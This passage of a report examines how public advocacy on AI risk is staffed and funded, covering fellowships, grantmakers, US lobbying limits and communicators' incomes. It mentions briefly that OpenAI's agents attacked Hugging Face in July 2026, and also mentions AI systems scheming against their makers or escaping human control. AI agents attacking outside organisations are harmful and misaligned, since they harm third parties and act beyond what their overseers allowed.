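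Readers cannot check the sorting themselves because Green-Lowe did not publish the list. Some of the organisations on it present themselves as mainstream think tanks, and others fear attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz. He considers this secrecy a mistake, but he did not want a quarrel over names to distract from his argument. He offered to show the list to people with a legitimate reason to see it, if necessary after a video call to establish trust.

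The count is a very limited measure of public advocacy. It combines communications directors with lobbyists, so people who address the public could make up most of the 55.75 or only a handful. It would miss a YouTuber or newsletter writer with no employer, who would not appear on any organisation's website. It also predates much of the hiring and grantmaking aimed at reaching mass audiences in 2025 and 2026.

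Later estimates rely heavily on Green-Lowe's count. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie estimates that the whole field of AI safety governance has roughly 45 non-technical organisations and 500 people, and that only about a fifth of those people are "knocking on doors rather than researching". Advocates made up 22 per cent of Green-Lowe's total, so Segerie's figure is probably the same ratio restated.

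Michael Dickens also cites Green-Lowe in a review of the field that he wrote for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The review covers 34 areas of work and identifies 77 organisations. Rethink Priorities staff drafted its executive summary, which states that, on quick estimates, work to get safety proposals adopted receives less than 10 per cent as much funding as research. In the main text, Dickens says he did not seriously try to measure how much work goes into research and how much into policy and advocacy, and gives only his sense that research gets far more.

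Dickens acknowledges other limits too. He had three months, no background in policy, and in some cases only an hour for a topic that could have filled a doctoral thesis. He also chose to concentrate on advocacy because he already thought it was neglected, so the review can't be used as an independent test of whether it is. Two of his four top project ideas concern AI risk, and both are forms of policy advocacy, namely talking to policymakers and drafting legislation. The other two concern animal welfare. The summary does mention briefings for journalists and peaceful public mobilisation, but a donor who followed the main recommendations would not fund anyone to make videos.

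### Places on training programmes

Many people get their first job in AI safety through a fellowship. Chris Clay reviewed these fellowships in 2025, after finishing a selective pre-university programme and then applying to others for six months without success. He spent about 30 hours on research and conversations with people in the field, and counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. As far as he knew, only three were for people who did not want to do research, and each accepted at most 2 per cent of applicants. Research fellowships typically accepted fewer than 5 per cent.

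Clay argues that this system selects the wrong people for advocacy and management. Many of those now doing such work first had to compete on research ability, so advocacy or management may be only their second-best skill. Someone slightly too weak at research to win a place might be exceptional at dealing with politicians, but would never get the chance to show it. Clay also thinks the large number of research programmes leads newcomers to treat research as the only respectable way in.

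Clay's acceptance rates count applications, so a person who applies to ten programmes is counted ten times. If only three programmes exist for everyone who is not a researcher, each will attract many applicants even if few people are suitable. His category of non-research work also includes running organisations, recruiting and operations (tasks such as contracts, payroll and events). He did not identify any of the three programmes as a training course for public communicators.

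People who hire for the field accepted some of this and disputed the rest. One manager would choose a former researcher over an outsider with an MBA for a senior management post, but he denied that employers care much about signs of devotion to the cause. He had hired at least four people who looked less committed on paper than either of Clay's two imaginary candidates. He admitted, though, that he would probably have missed two or three of them if whoever read their applications had not noticed what made them stand out. His experience supports Clay's claim that a fellowship employers already know gives candidates an advantage, though he disagrees about why.

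Another reader suggested that organisations hesitate to take on beginners in operations because a badly run event or payroll can damage the whole organisation. Employers may be just as wary of training public advocates, who would make their mistakes publicly and in the employer's name.

Several new routes have opened since Clay wrote. The Generator Residency, run by Constellation and Kairos, trains field-builders, and so does a new track at MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. The Astra Fellowship had two field-building fellows in the first half of 2026 but dropped its field-building track for the next round because Generator would replace it. The main new route for public communicators is the Frame Fellowship.

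Research training has far more places. A spring 2026 estimate was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete technical research fellowships that year. About 15 to 20 other programmes prepared people for governance and policy, and together had perhaps several hundred graduates a year. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS grew roughly twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now almost as hard as getting into Harvard.

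Public advocacy may not need 2,000 trainees as well. A field can use many researchers on separate problems, but an audience will follow only so many people who warn about AI. The stronger complaint is that good communicators who want an introduction to employers have few places to apply. PauseAI's local groups are a cheaper alternative, since volunteers can learn to organise and campaign there without winning a place on a programme, but they have to support themselves meanwhile.

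Completing a fellowship doesn't guarantee a job either. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025 and found that organisations could not take on all the junior people already available because they had too few senior staff to supervise them. They instead hired people who needed little help, and relied mainly on references from colleagues they trusted. Most interviews concerned technical work. In those about governance, employers wanted direct experience of government and the ability to explain technical matters to non-experts.

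A public communicator has one advantage in such a market, which is that employers can watch her videos before meeting her. She may still lack a trusted colleague who will vouch for her judgement, and a supervisor may be even harder to find than in research, because few organisations have employed public advocates for long. An inexperienced advocate may therefore benefit more from a senior colleague than from another grant to work alone.

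### What leaders say the field needs

Clay supported his case with a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, who ranked leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit. He described all seven of the top skills as related to management or communications. The hiring manager who defended technical recruits objected that strategy and knowledge of government fit neither category, and that plenty of people were already working to supply policy experts. He agreed that the field gives communicators and managers less status than the ranking suggests they deserve. The survey covered effective altruism as a whole, so it is weak evidence about which skills AI risk work needs.

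More direct evidence comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders of work on extinction and similar risks. In February 2026, the organisers surveyed people due to attend and published the answers of 59 who agreed to it. The group was already worried, with the median respondent putting the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25 per cent.

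In answer to one question, 58 respondents each chose up to three of 14 areas of work that they thought most needed "significantly more resources". Advocacy was in the top group, along with policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 per cent, or about nine people. 80,000 Hours is probably referring to this survey when it says that leaders consider advocacy the most under-resourced part of the field.

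The answers show where these leaders would add money or people, but not how much they would add or what they would cut to pay for it. The organisers described everything in the top group as engagement with institutions, which suggests meetings with officials at least as much as videos for the public. One respondent gave a reason that could apply to both, writing that a serious but survivable AI accident might open the way to strong laws, and that the response would depend heavily on work done beforehand.

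After the results came out, a critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with one school of thought and had recommended essays by some of its most prominent members. He said they had then polled the guests and published the result as the opinion of the field's leaders. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30 per cent of thinking on AI safety and similar risks. An organiser replied that readers' votes soon determined which essays were prominent, and that many guests had probably answered the poll before reading any.

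The dispute over the essays has little bearing on advocacy, because it concerned a separate finding that 73 per cent of respondents wanted more work on the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. The choice of guests matters more to the advocacy result. A second critic listed five schools of thought that the event might have underrepresented, including those around MIRI, PauseAI and academic machine learning, though an attendee thought that two or three had decent representation. More guests from PauseAI would presumably have raised the vote for advocacy, and more academics might have lowered it, so it isn't clear which way the selection biased the result.

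In their essays for the summit, attendees broadly agreed that the field is short of talent rather than money. If that were true of public advocacy, donors would do better to find and train people than to offer more grants. But most attendees run or fund organisations, so they are more likely to notice an unfilled post than an unfunded applicant. The Center for AI Policy had ten staff but could not find donors to keep paying them.

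### How a careers adviser rates the work

80,000 Hours lists AI safety advocacy as "Sometimes recommended — personal fit dependent", which means it expects advocacy to be the best choice for some people who suit it unusually well. Its advisers think the next few years may offer rare opportunities because many lawmakers are only now forming their views on AI and neither American party has settled on a position. They also see a gap in the workforce, because AI safety has traditionally attracted analytical people who move naturally into research, and some good communicators may not realise they have anything to offer.

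The main argument against a career in advocacy is that its results are uncertain. Many things can kill a bill, and when one passes, several groups usually claim the credit. 80,000 Hours thinks people who try to change public opinion get even poorer feedback, because so many others are talking about AI. It also warns that careless advocacy can damage other groups' credibility. It advises anyone without relevant experience to consider first spending a year working in a legislator's office, in public relations or on another cause. Moving from government into advocacy is easier than moving back, so someone who begins as an advocate may close off a career in public service.

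Although the rating covers public advocacy, the guide gives more weight to policy. Its worked example is California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency at AI companies. The governor had vetoed a more ambitious bill the year before. Much of the coalition behind that bill went on to support SB 53, and supporters dropped a requirement for outside audits to get it passed. Most of the seven employers on the guide's list lobby, draft laws or go to court, and the list doesn't include ControlAI or PauseAI. One of the anonymous experts behind the guide would rather newcomers met 50 people in Washington than wrote 50 pages. Another said that the field urgently needs people who can win press coverage and hold attention online, but few of the recommended employers offer that kind of work.

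### Vacancies, pay and retention

Leaders and careers advisers broadly agree that advocacy deserves more people. There is much less evidence on how many jobs come up, what they pay and how long they last, which advocates also need to know.

The best data on vacancies come from *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, a 2026 analysis of adverts on the 80,000 Hours job board. It covers 540 employers over the three years to March 2026. The board's editors tag each advert with the main skills required, often more than one. Research is tagged in 43 per cent of the adverts, policy in 24 per cent and outreach in 7 per cent. Among 440 adverts from nonprofits, 21 per cent were tagged for outreach and 47 per cent for research. The author concludes that people with strong outreach backgrounds will probably find work at nonprofits but not at AI companies or public institutions.

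Over the three years, 253 adverts listed outreach skills, or about seven a month across all employers and countries. Just over a third came from organisations that the author had classed as nonprofits. Not all outreach jobs involve public advocacy, since a communications job may involve promoting courses or research without ever mentioning extinction. The board also misses posts that employers fill privately and all the work that independent communicators create for themselves, so seven a month is a poor guide to how many people could make a living from public advocacy.

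The author warns that the same job may appear twice and that one advert may lead to several hires. A count of adverts doesn't show how many suitable people applied or whether anyone was hired. A three-year total also doesn't show whether demand rose after 2025, when donors began deliberately paying to reach mass audiences. Publishing the outreach figures by year would partly answer that, and the author has said she would like to repeat the analysis in 2027.

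The analysis does not include pay. Individual employers publish salary ranges, but PauseAI's range for a content creator, £25,000 to £80,000, is wide enough to fit an entry-level job or a senior one. One field-builder reports that technical jobs usually pay better than field-building, and they may also pay better than public advocacy. Even a good salary survey would leave out most independent communicators, whose income can change from month to month.

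The available figures on retention are for researchers. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety and that 10 per cent founded organisations in the field. Clay arrived at a similar retention rate for several technical and governance programmes, but had many reservations about the data. MATS is also among the most selective programmes, so the typical rate may be lower.

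The nearest equivalent for public advocates is the Frame Fellowship's placement rate of 60 per cent, which counts a contract for one video the same as a permanent job. To learn whether public advocacy can be a career, the organisers would have to ask the same people, including those who have stopped making videos about AI, what they live on two or three years later.

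## Grant records: who pays and on what terms

An advocate with no employer will probably have to ask a grantmaker for money eventually, and few grantmakers work on AI risk. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for people who seek or give grants, covers eleven of them. Its figures are partly guesses based on public statements, and they cover all AI safety work, of which public advocacy is a small part. This table shows nine of the eleven, with the average grant calculated from the other figures.

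| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | 226 | $1.8m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | unknown | unknown | $350m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 89 | $390,000 | $30m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | unknown | unknown | $100m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | 27 | $370,000 | $20m |
| Manifund | $6m | 234 | $26,000 | $6m |
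| OpenAI Foundation | none | none | none | $250m |
| Lightcone Commons | none | none | none | $20m |
| BlueDot Impact | none | none | none | $4m |

Of the other two funders, AISTOF gives perhaps $10 million a year and the Long-Term Future Fund perhaps $3 million. The list omits the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Coefficient's total covers only the grants it has published, and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another, as AISTOF does through Manifund.

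### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research, which favours people its staff have already heard of. But communicators can apply without an invitation under its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. The programme is mainly for training and events, though it also pays for books, newsletters, documentaries, YouTube videos and podcasts. Individuals and organisations can apply, for part-time or full-time projects. There is no deadline, and Coefficient expects to decide most applications within three months.

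Coefficient wants these projects to offer "thoughtful evidence-based discussion", and its hypothetical examples are fairly even-handed. One is a documentary series that presents good arguments on both sides of whether AI systems might scheme against their makers. Another is a book about life before, during and after the arrival of transformative AI that doesn't focus only on bad outcomes. A creator who wants to campaign for a halt to AI development could still apply, but her proposal would fit the funder's aims less closely.

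Coefficient sets no fixed grant amount. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice from the university's foundation office to science faculty, puts the average grant at around $300,000 and reports that Coefficient often gives support for several years. That average is second-hand and includes grants for training programmes and conferences, so it doesn't indicate what a lone podcaster is likely to be offered.

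Coefficient Giving's other relevant programme, a *Request for Proposals* on AI governance that closed in January 2026, was much less suitable for public advocates. Five of its six subjects consisted of "developing and vetting" something, such as policies or legal frameworks. For research projects, Coefficient preferred applicants who had a record of good research and worked with an established institution. A publication or website could qualify under "other projects", but Coefficient warned that proposals outside its main categories were less likely to succeed.

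Coefficient's governance programme typically preferred to start a new grantee on $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then consider renewing, possibly for more. It set a higher standard for general support, which a grantee can spend as it likes, than for money tied to a project. An organisation therefore had to prove itself on projects before it could expect the freedom of a salary or a long grant.

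Coefficient suggested that applicants spend at most an hour on the first form and expected the full proposal to take two to six hours. It aimed to reply within three weeks at each stage but usually gave no feedback on the first form. After closing the programme, it moved staff towards looking for gaps in the field themselves. That could help public advocacy if the staff consider it a gap, but unknown applicants now have one fewer way to get their attention.

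Rational Animations, a studio that makes animated YouTube videos, has depended on Coefficient more visibly than any other communicator has. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended a grant of €2.74 million (about $2.98 million) over two years for the animation costs of videos on AI and AI risk, rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology. The grant followed earlier support in May 2023 and equals about two-thirds of the roughly $4.4 million the studio says it has received.

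The grant, nearly $1.5 million a year, could support a standing team of animators, which few independent communicators can afford. It also created a large risk, because when a grant ends, an animation studio must find another donor of the same size or lose the people who make its videos. A presenter with a camera in the same position can cut her costs and keep publishing.

Kurzgesagt, a German studio that makes popular science videos, was in a safer position when it took money from the same funder, because it already had a very large audience and its own commercial income. Longterm Wiki's page *Effective Ventures Foundation* lists Coefficient grants to the studio of $3 million for short videos in March 2022 and $1.7 million for video production in May 2023. Kurzgesagt covers all of science, so only part of its work could count as public advocacy on AI risk.

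### Money for individuals

Small grants take more staff time per dollar than large ones. Checking a podcaster who wants $40,000 may take nearly as long as checking a think tank that wants $1 million, and most large funders have few staff. Based on estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient would give away about $14 million in 2026 for each of its 70 people working on AI safety, and the OpenAI Foundation would give away $125 million for each of its two. Funders with so much money per staff member have good reason to prefer large grants, even if they think small ones would do as much good per dollar.

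In its governance programme, Coefficient asked projects costing less than $200,000 a year to try other funders first. A creator paid Michaël Trazzi's rate of $2,000 a week for posting clips would receive $104,000 over a full year, well below that threshold. Coefficient's capacity-building programme has no such threshold and is explicitly open to small grants to individuals. Even so, most of the funders that specialise in individuals are near the bottom of the table.

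FLI's Digital Media Accelerator is the fund closest to public advocacy. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that, according to the fund's application form, FLI planned to spend $100,000 a month on it. That would be $1.2 million a year, enough to pay 11 people full time at Trazzi's rate. If FLI had spent at that rate for a full year, the fund's first 30 projects would have received an average of $40,000 each, the same amount Trazzi requested in total.

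These sums suit people who already have another income. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) looks for creators with an existing following, especially those who will cover AI safety regularly. Its examples include a daily news account on TikTok, a newsletter about research papers, and an education channel that adds a short series on jobs. Such a channel wouldn't need FLI's support for the rest of the year. Someone starting a channel from nothing would need money for much longer and would have no audience to show in the application.

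Manifund makes even smaller grants, averaging about $26,000, or 13 weeks at Trazzi's rate. Each regranter can back a project without persuading a committee, and money can arrive within days. Proposals and decisions are public, so an applicant may have to defend her rate of pay to anyone who comments, as Trazzi did. She can also point to the public record when she asks for more money.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, gives between $5,000 and $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. In mid-2026 it was in transition and warned of possible delays. It had not published a report on its payments for a long time, so the figure of $3 million a year for those payments is especially uncertain. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, began making fast grants to new projects and individuals in 2026. It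 plans to increase their total tenfold from $400,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. It uses the S-process, in which several recommenders each estimate how much good each additional dollar given to an applicant would do, and software turns their estimates into a suggested division of the money. One enthusiastic recommender can win an unusual project a substantial grant even if the others are unenthusiastic, which partly solves the problem of funders who think alike. But SFF's founder still sets the recommenders' general direction by choosing what to fund.

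Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, off-switches and committees with a veto. These are closer to campaigners' priorities than Coefficient's published programmes are. An organisation that wants the public to demand such measures should have a better chance with SFF, though the fund also supports research and constructive uses of AI. SFF closed its 2026 rounds between April and July and planned to announce recommendations between September and November, so a small organisation could run out of money while waiting.

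Lightcone Commons, announced in 2026, uses the same process but plans four rounds a year. Applications for its first round closed on 23 August, with recommendations due on 23 October. That two-month wait is easier than a five-month one, but a communicator with no savings may still have to take other work. By September, FLI was also warning creators that reviews were taking longer than normal.

### What charitable money can buy in the United States

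American tax law affects both what a grantee may say and what a donor wants to fund. Most nonprofits that receive tax-deductible gifts are charities under section 501(c)(3). They can spend any amount on educating the public but only a limited amount on lobbying, and they cannot support or oppose candidates for office.

By default, a charity must keep lobbying to an "insubstantial part" of its activities, and the law does not define lobbying for this purpose. Most charities can instead choose a clearer test under section 501(h), based on spending. According to Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501(h) Election?* (2021), this test covers two kinds of lobbying. Direct lobbying is communication with a legislator that expresses a view about specific legislation. Grassroots lobbying is communication with the public that expresses such a view and includes a call to action.

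Suppose a charity employs a video maker. If she explains how an AI system might escape human control, her work is education. If she praises a particular bill in Congress, her work is still not lobbying under this test, because a message to the general public counts only if it includes a specific call to action, according to Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election*. If she also asks viewers to call their senators and tell them to vote for the bill, the charity has engaged in grassroots lobbying.

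The limits depend on how much the charity spends on its charitable purposes in a year. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity may spend 20 per cent of the first $500,000 on lobbying, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of anything above that, up to a maximum of $1 million. For a charity that spends $1 million, this gives

0.20 × $500,000 + 0.15 × $500,000 = $175,000

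MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, explains that grassroots lobbying has a separate limit of a quarter of that amount. The charity could therefore spend up to $43,750 asking the public to contact lawmakers. If it did no grassroots lobbying, it could spend the whole $175,000 on direct lobbying.

| Charity's annual spending | Limit on all lobbying | Limit on grassroots lobbying |
|---|---|---|
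| $500,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| $1 million | $175,000 | $43,750 |
| $5 million | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| $17 million or more | $1 million | $250,000 |

A charity that exceeds its limit pays a tax of 25 per cent on the excess. If the charity in the example spent $215,000 on lobbying, it would owe $10,000. A charity that persistently exceeds its limit over four years can lose its tax exemption.

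The limits mainly affect people who want to mobilise viewers behind a bill, and have little effect on those who make general videos about AI risk. A charity using this test could not spend the $8 million that FLI allowed for its advertising campaign entirely on advertisements asking viewers to support a named bill, because its grassroots limit could never exceed $250,000. It could spend the full amount on advertisements making a general case for regulating AI.

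Limits on lobbying may push charities towards a weaker kind of message. Richard Ngo worried that public warnings can make things worse if they raise alarm without a concrete proposal, yet the law makes general warnings the easiest kind of message for charities to fund. Charities can still describe a policy in detail or even praise a bill, but they must limit how much they urge worried viewers to contact lawmakers about legislation.

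Advocates who want to lobby without limit can set up a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4), but donors cannot normally deduct gifts to one. For a donor who saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar given to charity, a $100 gift costs $65 if it goes to a charity and the full $100 if it goes to a 501(c)(4). Private foundations face heavy taxes if they pay for lobbying, so it is hard for them to fund these organisations for anything except educational work. Many groups therefore run a charity for research and education alongside a 501(c)(4) for campaigns, and find it easier to raise money for the charity.

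### Stipends for journalists

Longterm Wiki also records a Coefficient grant of $288,000 for an AI Safety Communications Centre, which would put journalists in touch with experts and give communications support to people in the field. The centre would not pay the journalists.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays stipends to journalists who work in established newsrooms, an arrangement the Washington Examiner has criticised. The centre says its donors have no say over what its journalists report. If so, these stipends are quite different from FLI's grants to creators, for which FLI sets priority topics.

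Editorial independence addresses only part of the concern. A newsroom that gets an AI reporter at little cost will probably run more stories about AI, even if nobody interferes with them, and donors may want that extra coverage. Critics can reasonably ask newsrooms to tell readers who pays the reporter. But newspapers have lost much of the advertising income that once paid for specialist reporters, and a story about an AI company may be true and important whoever pays for it. The fairest test would compare stories by donor-funded reporters with their colleagues' coverage of the same companies.

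### How much of the money pays for public advocacy?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and culture, has spent years tracing the funding of groups that warn about AI. Fortune (2025) reported that she had documented hundreds of groups promoting strict regulation or a moratorium, and had traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism. She named Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She put their combined spending at more than $1 billion. In October 2026 she published a larger map, *Nearly $3 Billion*, which totals $2.879 billion.

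David Sacks cited her earlier research as evidence that public distrust of AI is manufactured. That follows only if much of the money was spent on influencing the public. But the $1 billion was for efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk, which includes laboratory research, and the later map's subtitle calls its subject an "ecosystem". Such totals measure how much rich donors care about AI risk, but are little help in estimating how much anyone spent on persuasion.

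Known grants and budgets for mass communication total just under $19 million, which is less than 2 per cent of $1 billion and about 0.7 per cent of $2.879 billion. The total includes up to $8 million for FLI's advertising campaign, $4.7 million in two grants to Kurzgesagt, about $4.4 million for Rational Animations, $1.2 million for a year of FLI's accelerator, $288,000 for the communications centre and $250,000 for FLI's AI Narrative Project.

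The true share is certainly higher, although some of the $19 million paid for videos on other subjects. The figure leaves out the salaries of public advocates at ControlAI, PauseAI, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety, most sponsored videos, many small grants, and the paid time that some researchers spend giving interviews. But even if public advocacy had received five times as much, it would come to only about 3 per cent of Weiss-Blatt's larger total.

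A total of grants can count the same money twice, once when a donor gives it to an intermediary and again when the intermediary passes it on. The risk is greater in a field where large funders support smaller ones. A total that includes promises as well as payments, or that covers many years, will look much larger than the amount available to advocates in any one year.

Another weakness in Sacks's argument is that donors concentrated on persuading elite institutions over the past decade, though they had paid for some popular videos since at least 2022. The Seismic Foundation also found that the public still ranked existential risk last among its possible worries about AI, so if the money was meant to make people fear extinction, it had achieved little. It may have had more effect indirectly, by paying for research and experts that journalists then quoted, but this effect would be hard to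 separate from the influence of the events the journalists were reporting.

Weiss-Blatt is on much firmer ground about how few donors there are.

### Concentration and the new donors

Coefficient provided about 72 per cent of the roughly $554 million that the eleven funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave in 2025. Its share is expected to fall to about 56 per cent of $1.8 billion in 2026, which would reduce dependence on one donor. Funding would still be concentrated, because the three largest funders account for about nine-tenths of the total in both years. The OpenAI Foundation replaces SFF among those three in 2026.

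A new fund may also depend on an existing donor. Lightcone Commons got its initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others. Different people will assess its applications, so an applicant whom Coefficient has rejected may do better there. But if Moskovitz or Tallinn gave less, several funds would shrink at once. Longview Philanthropy is harder to judge because it moves most of its money through recommendations to rich donors, and its growth could come from many new donors or from a few very large gifts.

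Much of the new money comes from AI companies' shares. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, expects to give substantial sums for what it calls AI resilience. Its priorities in this area are biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave around $30 million in 2025 and plans to give $100 million in 2026. According to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, the nonprofit invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, and its interests include misuse of AI by malevolent people, cooperation between AI systems and AI welfare. Neither funder's priorities clearly cover a YouTuber who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, though a grant for something like public education on biosecurity is possible.

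Anthropic's founders and staff could become much larger donors. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Those pledges would have been worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, but they are not legally binding, and the founders would first have to turn shares into cash. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projected that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). His projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI completing planned stock market listings, which they had not done by early September.

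Berger was talking about all American philanthropy, including giving to hospitals and universities. If 1 per cent of the $40 billion went to AI risk, that would be $400 million a year, as much as Coefficient gave in 2025. If 1 per cent of that went to public advocacy, the $4 million would more than triple the planned budget of FLI's accelerator. Even a small share could therefore make a real difference to independent communicators, but there is no good evidence yet that they would get it.

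People in the field expect much of the money to go to technical research, the kind of work Anthropic does itself. A donor who has spent years there probably believes that careful companies can build powerful AI safely. She may not want to fund a campaign to stop them, and any shares she still held would lose value if the campaign succeeded. Stan raises a similar concern about investigators, whose funding increasingly depends on the value of the companies they investigate. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups, one of which was Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient.

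Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic but still gives priority to efforts to restrict AI, so the conflict of interest need not determine what a donor funds. Buterin, who does not depend on an AI company, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. The institute could then pay for campaigns that more cautious funders might avoid. Advocates who oppose the AI companies may have more success raising money from donors like Buterin than from the companies' staff.

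Communicators also have reason not to plan around money that hasn't arrived. Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund greatly increased funding for AI risk work in 2022, and some people left their jobs to start projects. FTX collapsed that November and the money disappeared, leaving more people to compete for what remained. Anthropic is a very different company from FTX, but a communicator who gives up a salary in the hope of donations from its staff would be taking a similar personal risk.

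By October 2026, large sums were going into elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. Leading the Future, which opposes regulation and started with more than $100 million, had received no new donations in the previous quarter. A video maker might earn good fees from one of these committees before an election, but the committee would have much less reason to pay her the following spring.

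## Accounts from independent communicators: income, freedom and insecurity

Most of the best-known independent communicators on AI risk started out unpaid. Some now live on grants or sponsorship, and one still takes no income from a show whose producer earns $120,000 a year.

Several independent communicators disclosed their finances in September 2025 in reply to Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), which estimated what YouTube channels on AI risk had cost to run. (GiveWell is a nonprofit that compares charities by how much good they do per dollar.) Marcus Abramovitch is the donor who had questioned Trazzi's rate of pay, and Austin Chen is a co-founder of Manifund. Nobody has audited the communicators' figures, and they had a reason to report low costs because the estimates ranked channels by audience per dollar.

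### Five ways of paying for the work

Robert Miles has relied mainly on grants. He explains technical problems in AI safety on his own YouTube channel and on Computerphile, a larger channel about computer science. He paid for his early videos himself and thinks he first asked for money in about 2018, when he received around $40,000 for a year. In September 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $60,000, which it treated mostly as a renewal (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). When the fund first supported him, his own videos averaged about 20,000 views, and those on Computerphile often passed 100,000. By March 2024, his channel had 145,000 subscribers, according to the podcast episode *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube host)* (2024).

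Abramovitch and Chen first estimated that Miles's work cost $1 million over ten years, counting his time at about $100,000 a year whether or not anyone paid for it. Miles doubted that he had received anything like that much, and when he asked an AI tool to add up his grants, the total was only about $300,000. He had expected more, and decided that "I am not good at asking for money". By that estimate, grants covered less than a third of the cost, and some of the grant money went to other projects. Miles bore much of the remaining cost himself, with some help from viewers who support him through Patreon, a site for monthly payments to creators. He now mentors newer creators through the Frame Fellowship.

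Drew Spartz took a larger financial risk. By September 2025 he had spent $100,000 on videos for his channel, Species, and about a year of his own time, which Abramovitch valued at another $100,000. His longest video, at 40 minutes, earned about $7 in advertising per 1,000 views, and his shortest, at ten minutes, earned about $4. One of his videos has had 10 million views, which at those rates would have earned $40,000 to $70,000, or about half of the $100,000 he had spent. By April 2026 he had more than 300,000 subscribers.

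Nathan Labenz comes closest to earning an ordinary salary from an audience. His podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, covers AI in general, including its risks. Abramovitch and Chen estimate that it earned about $500,000 over two years from sponsorship and YouTube. Labenz broadly confirmed that it spent the same amount, half on production and half on his pay of $125,000 a year. Abramovitch thought his time was worth twice that, which would mean the show lost $250,000 over the two years. Even so, it can keep going without donations. A podcast about AI in general can attract sponsors who would not fund one devoted to warning about AI risk.

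Liron Shapira started his show Doom Debates in mid-2024 to argue with guests about whether AI is likely to destroy humanity. He explained how he pays for it in *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications* (2026), a talk to the first Frame fellows. He worked unpaid for a year, living on savings and income from his relationship coaching startup. Then a viewer gave him one Bitcoin, and he hired a full-time producer and had a studio built. He told the fellows he had no advice for them if they could not afford to work unpaid.

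By mid-2026, viewers had given the show more than $200,000, according to Shapira's *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* Three of the 70 donors gave $185,000 of that, including $150,000 from one person. Production costs $150,000 a year, including $120,000 for the producer. Advertising brings in about $5,000 a year and newsletter subscriptions $4,700, together less than 7 per cent of the budget. In August the show needed $50,000 to last until the end of 2026, and Daniel Brockman donated all of it. Shapira said that if the money ran out he would continue alone, with fewer and rougher episodes. He has promised to take no income from the show before 2028.

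Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter mainly about AI, and usually publishes five posts a week. Everything is free, and paying subscribers get nothing extra. He says their money motivates him and helps him justify spending more time on writing. The newsletter directory Reletter lists the number of paying subscribers in the hundreds. He also works as a consultant for $1,000 an hour, or $500 for non-commercial projects he considers clearly worthwhile. He does not say how much he earns in total from either source, but his consulting rate suggests that he does not need to live on the newsletter alone.

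### What it takes to earn $100,000

Suppose a communicator wants to earn $100,000 a year from patrons who each pay $5 a month. Substack, a newsletter platform, keeps 10 per cent, as the title of Sacra's *Justin Gage, founder of Technically, on how Substack earns its 10% take* indicates, and card companies take a further share. If fees come to 15 per cent in all, each patron is worth

$5 × 12 × 0.85 = $51 a year

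and she needs $100,000 ÷ $51, or about 1,960 patrons. Card companies usually add a fixed charge to each payment, which is a large part of $5, so she may need somewhat more. She would also have to pay for editing, equipment and insurance out of the $100,000.

The audience she needs depends on what share of readers will pay. Substack told Fortune (2021) that writers can typically expect 5 to 10 per cent of their free readers to become paying ones. She would need about 19,600 subscribers at 10 per cent and about 39,200 at 5 per cent. Substack profits when writers join, so it has a reason to sound optimistic, and its figure applies to people who have already signed up for a newsletter. Shapira assumed that only 1 per cent of his audience would pay, and at that rate she would need an audience of 196,000. His own newsletter had about 1,000 subscribers in February 2026.

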